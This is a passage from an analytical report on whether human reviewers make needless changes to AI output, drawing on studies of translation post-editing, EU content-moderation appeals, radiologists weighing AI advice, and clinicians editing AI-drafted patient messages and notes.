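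The first answers of Almog's workers also differed from the AI's on nearly half of the images, so a worker who wanted to look independent only had to stick to a few more of those answers. A caseworker who agrees with 98 percent of an AI system's drafts has very few disagreements to insist on. To look equally independent, the caseworker would have to invent objections to drafts that seem right, which takes more effort and is harder to excuse. Almog's workers never altered a finished output that they agreed with, so the experiments don't show whether people would invent objections.

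Unlike most reviewers, the workers in Almog's study also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and may have felt some loyalty to their own. Reviewers who see the system's output first have no answer of their own to defend, so they may find it easier to agree.

A reviewer could face more pressure than Almog's workers in one respect. If a worker's first answer matched the AI's, Almog didn't count it as reliance, so the specialist's figures gave the worker no reason to feel embarrassed. An approval log usually doesn't make this distinction, so a caseworker who calculated the award independently and reached the draft's figure can still appear to have relied on the AI.

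These experiments don't measure the effect of a mandate, because no law required anyone to review the AI's answers. But a mandate that makes an organisation log its reviewers' decisions could create the kind of visibility Almog studied. The effect would then depend on what reviewers think their managers want. A manager worried about proving meaningful human involvement may dislike a long run of approvals, while one who bought the system to save time may be more annoyed by overrides. Almog's workers used the AI less even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them on accuracy, so telling reviewers that only good decisions matter may not remove the pressure. Almog's 2026 revision of *Barriers to AI Adoption* suggests making individual choices less visible, but an organisation may need records of those choices to show that its reviewers don't just approve everything.

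## Do editors of machine-written text make changes it does not need?

Almog's workers could only keep or switch an answer about a photograph. In post-editing, translators correct a machine's translation and can change any word, including those that were already right. Researchers can compare the machine's version with the editor's and judge whether each change was needed.

The international standard ISO 18587, published in 2017, covers full post-editing by people, which aims for text comparable to a human translation. A client who writes it into a contract creates a small human-in-the-loop mandate. The editor first judges whether the machine's text needs editing, then keeps as much of it as possible. Light post-editing, which the standard doesn't cover, aims only for accurate, understandable text, and common industry guidance tells editors not to make purely stylistic changes. Under these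 rules, a long stretch of untouched text can be a good result, whereas a data protection regulator might take it as a reason to look more closely.

Translation researchers call a change essential if the machine translation was wrong in meaning or grammar, and preferential if the translation was already accurate and grammatical. In *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019), one of the 33 student editors made a clearly preferential change by replacing *miten*, Finnish for "how", with *kuinka*, which means the same. Not every preferential change is needless, though, because some make a correct but clumsy sentence read better.

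### Counting the changes

Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, analysed how five translation students edited a 385-word BBC text machine-translated from English into Finnish. The students were told to do light post-editing. Koponen and Salmi judged each edited word themselves and found that 271 of 679 edits (40 percent) were unnecessary, and that 36 of those introduced a mistake. The students also did not correct 36 words that needed it.

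The student who edited the most words, 169, also made the most edits that were both unnecessary and wrong. The student who edited the fewest, 89, accounted for more than half of the errors the group left untouched.

When Koponen and colleagues extended the analysis to all 33 students, 45 percent of 5,138 edits were unnecessary. Pairs of researchers agreed about 90 percent of the time on whether an edit was necessary. The share of unnecessary edits was 29 percent for a statistical translation system, 37 percent for a neural one and 64 percent for an older kind that relies on grammar rules.

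The rule-based translation needed the fewest corrections but received the most edits, largely because of the word "you". Finnish has a singular and a plural "you" and can often leave the pronoun out. The rule-based system always used the plural and nearly always included the pronoun, and many students deleted it or switched to the singular. Koponen and colleagues counted these edits as unnecessary because the students were supposed to ignore style. But each student's text combined sentences from three systems that handled "you" differently, so some students were repairing an inconsistency that the experiment had created, and a reader might well prefer their version.

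Editors who make more unnecessary changes can still produce the better text. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, encouraged 16 language technology researchers to edit French machine translations of their own abstracts, and also recruited four editors with a background in translation or linguistics. Minder and colleagues then annotated 24 abstracts that both groups had edited. The researchers made 32 percent of their changes to passages that were already correct, compared with 25 percent for the other group. But the researchers properly corrected 72 percent of the machine's errors, while the other group corrected 54 percent. On a 100-point quality scale, the machine's text averaged 62, the other group's versions 78 and the researchers' versions 87.

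| Editors | Changes to text that was already correct | Number of those that introduced an error | Errors left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five students (Koponen and Salmi) | 271 of 679 (40%) | 36 | 36 |
| 33 students (Koponen and colleagues) | 2,317 of 5,138 (45%) | 148 | 185 |
| Language technology researchers (Minder and colleagues) | 132 of 417 (32%) | 33 | 68 |
| Translators and linguists (Minder and colleagues) | 75 of 302 (25%) | 26 | 131 |

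The rows are only roughly comparable because the two Finnish studies count edited words, the French one counts annotated passages, and the five students are among the 33. In every study, the researchers decided which changes were necessary without asking a client or a reader.

An edit can improve a text that did not need editing. *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak tests for language models, used machine translations that a native speaker had corrected. Annotators later reviewed 30 of the translations this person had chosen to edit and judged that 16 had not needed it. The paper also reports that the edits nearly always improved the text. Both findings can be true because an accurate sentence may still be awkward. Any study of edits to prose, including clinicians' changes to AI drafts, can therefore reach different results depending on whether it measures need or improvement.

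### Editing the output of language models

Newer studies use translations by language models, which usually read more smoothly. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 students edited ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a 127-word German news article about inflation. The researchers coded 132 instances, of which 67 were errors by ChatGPT, 37 were preferential changes and 28 were errors that students introduced by over-editing.

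These figures show how much editors differ. Twelve students produced all 132 instances, including an average of more than five preferential changes or new errors each in a very short text. The other eight made only changes that the researchers considered correct and necessary. The figures don't give a rate of needless changes, because the 132 instances are not a count of every edit.

Smoother machine output may lead editors to make fewer changes, even where the text needs them. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, used GPT-5 to translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied, natural French. They randomly assigned each version to six master's students. Those who edited the more natural version seemed to make fewer edits overall, but also missed more errors and made fewer successful corrections.

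Each group had only six students, so the difference is tentative. It is still slight evidence against the idea that editors make a fixed number of changes to show they have been working, because the more natural text offered just as many opportunities to swap one good word for another. The study's coding scheme is also well suited to finding needless changes, because it divides edits to correct passages into those that add value, those that make no difference and those that introduce an error.

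Language models also edit heavily when they replace human editors. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that human post-editors changed 52 percent of the segments in a set of draft translations, while language models changed between 87 and 99 percent of human drafts. The comparison doesn't show how many of those changes were needless. But a language model has no job to protect, so heavy editing alone doesn't show that an editor wants to look useful.

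### What motives can the studies separate?

Nitzke and Gros, in *Translation Revision and Post-editing*, call unnecessary changes over-editing. It may begin before the editor has found any fault. A translator reads the original, thinks of a translation and then sees that the machine's is different. The machine's version may be perfectly good, but the translator now has an alternative in mind. Even a reviewer who sees the output before giving an answer can therefore have their own answer to defend, as Almog's workers did.

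Nitzke and Gros cite a 2016 experiment by Mellinger and Shreve that supports this explanation. Nine people worked with suggestions from a translation memory, a database of earlier translations. They had instructions to leave a suggestion alone if it didn't need changing, but they changed 60 percent of the exact matches that needed no change. They also left about a quarter of the inexact matches unchanged, all of which needed changes. Mellinger and Shreve thought that comparing two texts had led people to look for mistakes. Since the suggestions came from stored translations, distrust of AI is an unlikely cause.

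Habit and high standards could produce the same edits. Nitzke and Gros write that some translators feel an urge to perfect a text even when the guidelines ask for less. They also describe a 2013 study by de Almeida in which 20 people edited a 1,008-word technical text and made an average of 45 preferential changes each, or about one every 22 words.

Editing software can also influence how much people change. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 professional translators to edit the same documents, and highlighted possible errors for 18 of them. Translators working into Italian edited about 5 percent of the text without highlights and 12 to 16 percent with them. Those working into Dutch edited less with highlights, 9 to 11 percent compared with 14 percent without. Only three translators worked under each condition in each language, so personal habits may explain much of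 this.

Most of the translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing, which is a reason to be careful with what editors say about their own motives. Some of the influence was useful. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the text, and translators who saw highlights edited 16 to 20 percent more of them than those who didn't.

Pay gives some editors a plainer reason to make unnecessary changes. Some translation companies base pay on edit distance, which measures how much of the machine's text the editor altered. Suppose a company pays 3 cents for each word left alone and 10 cents for each word changed. A 1,000-word text with 100 necessary one-word changes earns the editor $37. Adding 45 preferential changes, about as many as de Almeida's participants made, raises the fee to $40.15. Under a flat fee, those 45 changes would take time and earn nothing extra. An hourly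 rate would pay for that time whether or not the changes were needed.

The coding studies can't show how often editors respond to such incentives, because none of them varied the pay or whether a client could see the changes. Almog varied whether workers' switches were visible. A translation company could test the effect of visibility by telling a random half of its editors that the client will see every change marked.

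Like the students in the forecasting experiments, the student editors made many unnecessary changes with no employer or client to impress. They may still have cared how they looked to their teachers, who were running the research and would read the results. They may also have assumed, because they were asked to edit, that edits were expected.

### When a rule rewards the change itself

American copyright law gives people a more direct reason to alter machine output. The US Copyright Office said in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, that writing prompts does not generally make someone the author of what an AI system produces. A person who creatively modifies the output can hold copyright in the modifications, but the raw output remains unprotected.

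Two months later a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The applicant, Stephen Thaler, had listed a machine as the sole author of an image, so the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute.

This position favours the kind of edit that post-editing guidance discourages. Correcting a verb ending probably involves too little creativity to qualify for protection, even if the sentence badly needed it. Rewriting a paragraph that was already clear is more likely to qualify. A publisher with a machine-written book could therefore have a sound commercial reason to order changes that do nothing for readers. The publisher would be seeking ownership, which is a more tangible benefit than appearing busy.

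Token edits would gain the publisher little, because competitors could still copy everything the editor left unchanged. The publisher therefore has an incentive to rewrite a lot or not edit at all. This incentive comes from an optional benefit, not a human-in-the-loop mandate, since nobody has to edit the output before publishing it.

Ownership didn't depend on the editor's changes in any of the translation studies, so they provide no evidence that people edit more when it does. Comparing publishers' habits before and after January 2025 wouldn't settle the question either, because the Copyright Office had already taken much the same view in its registration guidance of March 2023.

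## What happens in content moderation?

Social media moderators have little room for cosmetic edits. Unlike translators, who can reword any sentence, they have only a few options, such as leaving a post up, taking it down or limiting who can see it. A moderator who wanted to look busy would usually have to remove a harmless post or restore a harmful one, and somebody might complain. EU law requires platforms to involve people in handling those complaints and to publish how many decisions they reverse, so there are plenty of figures on overrides.

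### From automated removal to appeal

When someone posts a photograph, software typically estimates the chance that it breaks the platform's rules. If the chance is very high, the software removes the post immediately. If the chance is in the middle range, a moderator decides. Users can also report posts that the software missed. Most enforcement happens before any person looks at the post. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025.

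Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, the platform must give the user reasons for its decision and say whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, as does anyone who reported a post that the platform left up. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body or to court.

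The human-in-the-loop mandate in Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act covers users' complaints. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated means. The article doesn't apply to the original removal, which software can make alone. The word "supervision" leaves some doubt about whether a person must look at every complaint. Staff don't have to show that they made a difference. The platform must give the user reasons for its decision, but it can do so as easily when it upholds a removal as when it reverses one.

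Platforms must also report how accurate their automated tools are. Since July 2025, they have had to report the tools' precision and recall on a template from the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Precision is the share of automated removals that were correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the tools caught. The template's staffing section requires the largest platforms to report only the number of moderators and their language skills. Outsiders can therefore see an error rate for the software but not for the people who review its decisions.

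Even the software figures are hard to interpret. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports to use the template with a public EU database of individual moderation decisions. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements. X's database entries listed almost none of its decisions as involving automation, although it appeared to make them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Researchers couldn't rely on these labels to compare human decisions with automated ones.

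### How employers measure moderators

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) describes Facebook moderators who typically had only a few seconds for each item. In testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, Wagner spoke of processes that seem automated except for "three to five seconds" of human checking. At five seconds each, a moderator who worked for eight hours without a break would decide 5,760 items. That pace favours whichever decision takes the fewest clicks. If the software's answer is already selected, the moderator saves time by agreeing. If removing a post is quicker than clearing it, moderators will remove more harmless posts, but out of haste rather than a wish to look useful.

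An employer can also ask an auditor to recheck some of a moderator's decisions and score the moderator on how often they agree. If the target is 98 percent and the auditor checks 200 decisions a month, the moderator can have at most four disagreements, and an override made for show is likely to be one of them. This scoring therefore discourages performative intervention, but it also encourages moderators to predict what the auditor will decide. If a moderator thinks a post is satire but expects the auditor to side with the software, the safe choice is to let the removal stand. A moderator who approved every removal unread would only just miss the target if the software were right 97.6 percent of the time, which is the precision TikTok reports, and the auditor never made a mistake.

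The effect of a productivity target depends on what the employer counts. A moderator gains nothing by changing the software's answer if every decision counts equally, but has a reason to take down harmless posts if only removals count. Staff who handle complaints could face pressure in either direction. Their manager may welcome a few extra reversals as proof of a fair process, or may see reversals as admissions of error and prefer staff to uphold the original decisions.

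Many moderators probably have less need to invent changes than the caseworker in the benefits office, because software handles the clear cases and leaves them the difficult ones. If the software's suggestion is wrong for a fifth of those difficult posts, a moderator who reviews 1,000 a day will come across about 200 real errors, and correcting them is enough to show that the moderator is needed. The pressure to invent changes is probably greater for people who check removals that the software was already confident about.

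Job cuts could add to the pressure on moderators to intervene for show. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks, an e-commerce news site. The remaining staff may feel they need to prove their worth, but if they have less time for each post, they may agree with the software more often.

### Are some moderators there for appearances?

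Wagner argues that Facebook employed moderators partly to give the impression that people were in control. An algorithm decided which complaints reached a person, based on factors such as the number of complaints and whether the media had covered the story. The moderator, who was badly paid and had little relevant training, decided within seconds, and another algorithm checked the decision for consistency. Wagner accepts that moderators may do some work that machines can't, but concludes that they are also there "to suggest a limited degree of human agency".

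Wagner's argument resembles Crootof and colleagues' account of the "stand-in" role, and it likewise doesn't show that reviewers make needless changes. It predates the Digital Services Act and relies on press reports and earlier research about working conditions. Wagner did not measure any moderators' decisions.

Wagner's proposed solution could itself encourage needless changes. It is a set of seven criteria for recognising "quasi-automation", in which a person merely rubber-stamps a machine's decisions. Most concern working conditions, such as time, training and access to information. Under the last, reviewers should have the authority to change decisions and "actually do so on a regular basis". Wagner considers it highly likely that reviewers who very rarely disagree with the machine have too little agency.

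If 97.6 percent of removals are correct, a perfect reviewer would override about one in 42. It isn't clear whether Wagner would call that "very rarely", but better software would make the test harder to pass because there would be fewer errors to override. Wagner hopes that companies would respond by giving reviewers more time and training, but it would be cheaper to tell reviewers to disagree more.

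### What reversal rates can show

Over the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' reports, puts the reversal rate at 39.1 percent.

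The independent bodies that hear disputes under the DSA reverse an even larger share of the decisions they consider. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the largest of these bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for another, User Rights, where Eder and Russo work.

| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Share decided against the platform |
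|---|---|---|
| Large platforms, own complaint systems | July–December 2025 | 39.1% of 45.3 million |
| TikTok | July–December 2025 | 46.2% |
| YouTube | July–December 2025 | 9.6% |
| SHEIN, an online shop | July–December 2025 | 93.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 59% of 2,907 |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025–March 2026 | 88% of 10,285 |
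| User Rights, after substantive legal review | 2025 | 72.1% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 2025 | 84.4% |

These percentages apply only to challenged decisions, and the reversal rate can be almost the same whether reviewers are accurate or guessing. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 20,000 of them. Half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed complain, along with 1 percent of everyone else whose post was removed. The platform then receives 10,000 justified complaints and 9,800 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 51 percent of the challenged removals, all correctly. A reviewer who tossed a coin would reverse 50 percent, and almost half of those reversals would restore posts that broke the rules.

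The reversal rate also depends on who complains. In the same half-year, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions to people who kept making manifestly unfounded complaints, so its low reversal rate may partly reflect many hopeless appeals. Users may also give up if complaining is difficult. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

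An outsider could try to avoid the selection problem by comparing reversals with the software's error rate. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025. If 2.4 percent were wrong, as its precision figure implies, it made about 6.2 million errors. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, so even if users had challenged every error, about 900,000 of the reversals would seem to have been needless.

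This calculation isn't reliable enough to support that conclusion. Trujillo and colleagues found only 169 million of these actions in the public database, which would make the number of errors smaller still. TikTok (2025) counted 27.8 million pieces of content removed in the previous half-year, so "actions" must cover much more than removed videos. Some complaints may have concerned posts that TikTok left up, which are not among its removals. TikTok's accuracy checks may also have missed errors that became obvious once users explained the context. In that case, the reversals were right and the precision figure was too high.

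Neither the platforms' reports nor Wagner's article isolates performative changes by moderators. A platform could look for them with an experiment like Almog's. It would randomly vary whether managers see each moderator's reversal rate, and ask experts to judge the complaints without knowing what the moderators had decided.

### Dispute bodies and the value of a reversal

A moderator scored on agreement has a reason to conform, but a dispute body may benefit from disagreeing with platforms. Users can choose which certified body hears their case, so a body that nearly always sided with platforms might attract few users. Overturning platforms' decisions also helps justify its existence. Appeals Centre Europe reports that it decided for users more than half the time, both when platforms had removed content and when they had left it up, and says this "shows the importance of dispute settlement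 bodies".

The DSA limits this incentive. A body can't link its members' pay to the outcome of a case, and the fees it charges platforms can't exceed its costs. Its rulings also aren't binding, so platforms can ignore bad ones, though they ignore many others too. Eder and colleagues report that Meta's platforms ended up handling content in line with User Rights' view in only about 13 percent of cases, compared with nearly 90 percent at TikTok.

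The highest reversal rates partly reflect missing evidence. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times in the year to March 2026, mostly over suspended accounts. Nobody had assessed the content in these cases, so the rulings don't show whether the platforms were wrong. Eder and colleagues describe the same problem at User Rights, which based 66 percent of its decisions in one large group of cases on missing information. Nearly all of these decisions favoured the user.

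Default rulings override platforms' decisions without review, but they result from a rule about uncooperative platforms, not from a reviewer's wish to look useful. The Appeals Centre has also urged platforms to send it the content in every case. A body that cared only about its number of reversals would have less reason to do this, because seeing the content would probably lower the Centre's overall reversal rate. It sided with the user in only 35 percent of the suspension cases it could examine.

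Some of the Appeals Centre's reversals are easy to justify. For example, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. Reviewers will disagree more often about whether a joke is hateful, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether a reversal in such a case was needless.

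A reviewer can also be useful without reversing a decision. A moderator with five seconds and two buttons can show disagreement only by changing the decision, but the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. It can therefore uphold a removal and still point out that the rule behind it is unclear. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board reviews only a few of Meta's decisions, including some of the most complex, so a high reversal rate among them would reveal very little about ordinary moderation.

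## What do clinicians do with AI advice and drafts?

Researchers can often compare a clinician's decision with the judgment of senior specialists or with the patient's later outcome, whereas content moderators seldom find out whether a reversal was right. This makes it easier to tell whether clinicians improve the result when they depart from an AI system's output, but not why they depart from it.

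### Radiologists who discount good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw, along with the X-ray, an AI system's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

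The AI saw only the X-rays, yet it was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its estimates and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them. But seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though they paid attention to them, as the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, bringing their estimates about 4 percent closer to the specialists' answers.

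Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing gain by two mistakes. One is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The researchers describe how a radiologist combines the two opinions with this formula:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The odds are the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that they don't. The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply those odds. Someone who weighs both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own initial odds (*d*) correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1, but the radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of disease, and the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by nine. Full weight on both would give a final estimate of 69 percent, but the radiologists' estimated weights would give only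 34 percent.

The other mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and put the chance of disease at 40 percent. The AI's estimate is 30 percent, well above the 15 percent typical of such patients, so the radiologist takes it as support and raises their own. But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account and is still lower than the radiologist's, which may be a reason for the radiologist to go lower. In 22.5 percent of assessments, treating the AI as independent would have moved the radiologist in the wrong direction. The AI's help was useful when it was confident that disease was absent and harmful when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

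The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight even though no manager was comparing their answers with the AI's, and a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Almog's freelancers, by contrast, relied less on AI when someone could see them do it. The radiologists also gave their own estimates with the AI's beside them, rather than reviewing a finished report. The experiment therefore shows that experts can waste good advice through honest errors of reasoning, but it doesn't test whether they wanted to justify their role.

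Radiologists may also learn to trust an AI system over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the software's alarms at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Such a sharp drop would be hard to explain if they had been rejecting alarms mainly to show their independence.

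The radiologists may have learned which alarms to believe, or they may have checked less carefully because each one's monthly number of scans nearly doubled over the period. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to reveal a modest number of bad decisions. Some radiologists still rejected half of all alarms, while others accepted nearly every one.

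### Letting software decide how many people look

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to give most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, tested a more cautious division of labour. Traditionally, two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, software in the trial gave each image a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

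The final results cover 105,934 women. Between screening rounds, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group with two readers and no AI (HealthDay, 2026). A lower figure is better because these are mostly cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The trial's main conclusion was that the AI-supported method was no worse. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) recounts earlier analyses in which the method detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

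Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. So the radiologists who worked with AI didn't raise more false alarms overall. But MASAI compared two whole screening systems, so this result can't show how often radiologists overrode the software or whether their overrides helped.

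The trial is still relevant to reviewers who have little to correct. A second radiologist reading low-risk mammograms will agree with the first nearly every time, like the caseworker with 980 correct drafts. MASAI removed many of those second readings without apparent harm to patients, and a radiologist still looked at every image.

### Fear of blame

Radiologists have another reason to care about the record, because a patient's lawyer may read it. In a mock-jury study by Michael Bernstein and others, published in 2025, more than 1,300 participants were more likely to hold a radiologist responsible for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that radiologists who miss something AI detected could be worse off than if they had missed it without AI.

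Suppose a radiologist thinks an alarm has a 5 percent chance of being right. Ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan would cause the radiologist one unit of trouble, and the blame for missing a real problem would cause 15. The expected trouble is 0.75 units for dismissing the alarm and 0.95 for following it, so the radiologist dismisses it. If having the alarm on record raises the blame for a miss to 25 units, the expected trouble for dismissing it rises to 1.25, and following it becomes the safer choice even though the radiologist's opinion of the scan hasn't changed.

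A radiologist who orders an extra scan after an AI alarm, to avoid blame for a possible miss, is acting defensively, and the patient may not need the scan. But the radiologist has accepted the AI's output, so the scan isn't a performative intervention, and it would look like agreement in an override log. Fear of blame can also produce overrides, for instance when the software finds nothing and the radiologist orders another scan just in case. Such an override would be hard to distinguish from one made for show, although someone who only wanted to display independence could just as well dismiss an alarm.

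Information about the software reduces the pressure. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they learned the AI's error rates. Someone who knows that most of a system's alarms are false can more easily understand why a radiologist dismissed one.

A visible second look also reduces blame. In a follow-up study with a missed brain bleed, 75 percent of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so jurors were giving credit for the checking itself. A similar record would help a caseworker with an empty override log, since it shows effort without requiring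 any change. It could also encourage people to take a second look just to have it on record.

These studies measured opinions about a hypothetical case, as Penn State notes, and did not observe radiologists at work. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether liability made their participants willing to raise their estimates but not lower them. They rejected this explanation because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that disease was absent. Reading old X-rays in an experiment carries no risk of a lawsuit, though, so the pressure could be stronger in a hospital.

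### Messages that clinicians rewrite

Drafts leave more room for needless changes than alarms do. Several large American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, and the clinician can send the draft, edit it or start from a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. In three pilots with real patients, clinicians initially used 12 to 20 percent of the drafts. In one of these pilots, use later rose to 36 percent after nurses joined, but only 2.6 percent of its drafts needed little or no editing before clinicians used them.

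Clinicians elsewhere have been more willing to use drafts. In a hospital that doesn't work in English, they started from the AI's reply in 58 percent of messages, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft typically kept about 86 percent of its words. They wrote faster but took longer to read before acting, which cancelled out the time saved.

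In a study that Mass General Brigham describes, 58 percent of GPT-4's replies to hypothetical messages from cancer patients were acceptable without any editing, which is far more than 2.6 percent. That difference doesn't show that most of clinicians' editing is unnecessary. Seven percent of the replies would have been unsafe without editing, and a clinician who answers a real patient may know things that someone judging an invented case doesn't, such as which clinic is open on Friday.

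Much of clinicians' editing adds local knowledge. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors spent much of their effort adapting generic answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. A translation researcher might call such edits preferential, since the original was correct, but the edits probably matter to a patient who needs to know what a particular hospital does.

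Even useful edits can take more time than the AI draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own. The researchers estimated the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with real clinicians' replies, an approach that *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) sets out. Two replies can differ and be equally good, so not every difference is a necessary edit.

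### Notes that clinicians sign

Other software listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reviews the draft, changes it and signs it into the patient's record. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. They divided the changes into 713 passages and recorded what each edit affected:

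| What the edit affected | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone, politeness and degree of certainty | 7.2% |

Some passages appear in more than one row. Most edits concerned clinical facts, such as replacing "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 milligrams, unlike the token rewording a reviewer might do to show that they had reviewed the draft. But the coding scheme could have missed some token rewording, because it had no category for replacing an ordinary phrase with another that means the same thing. Guo and colleagues also didn't check whether the edits were correct, and say they can't tell from the text alone why a clinician made them.

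An auditor who compared the notes with recordings could easily mistake a good edit for a needless one. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 appointments and estimated that more than 45 percent of edited notes contained something the AI's input didn't support, often because the clinician had information the software lacked, such as a recent test result. They separate these additions from edits that reflect personal preference, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, which are more likely to be needless. Several of the researchers worked for Abridge, which sells this kind of software.

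Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit AI drafts. In one pilot, 31 physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 notes unchanged and altered a median of 9 percent of the words, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found similar extremes among 207 clinicians, of whom four changed almost nothing and 28 made very large changes. Medical specialty didn't explain these differences. Personal habit is a likely reason, and it would lead some clinicians to edit heavily even if nobody measured their edits.

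The published percentages from a survey of British family doctors don't show that anyone corrected notes without finding errors in them. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that, of 141 doctors who used the software, 41 percent said they corrected nearly every note and 44 percent found errors in only 10 to 30 percent of notes. These could be two entirely different groups of doctors.

### Do the edits make drafts better?

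*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) came closest to reproducing a human-in-the-loop mandate. A Google system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and treatment plan. An experienced primary care doctor had to review the case, edit the draft where necessary and approve the message before it was sent, or arrange to speak to the patient instead. The doctors often edited the notes, but an independent panel found no significant improvement in their quality.

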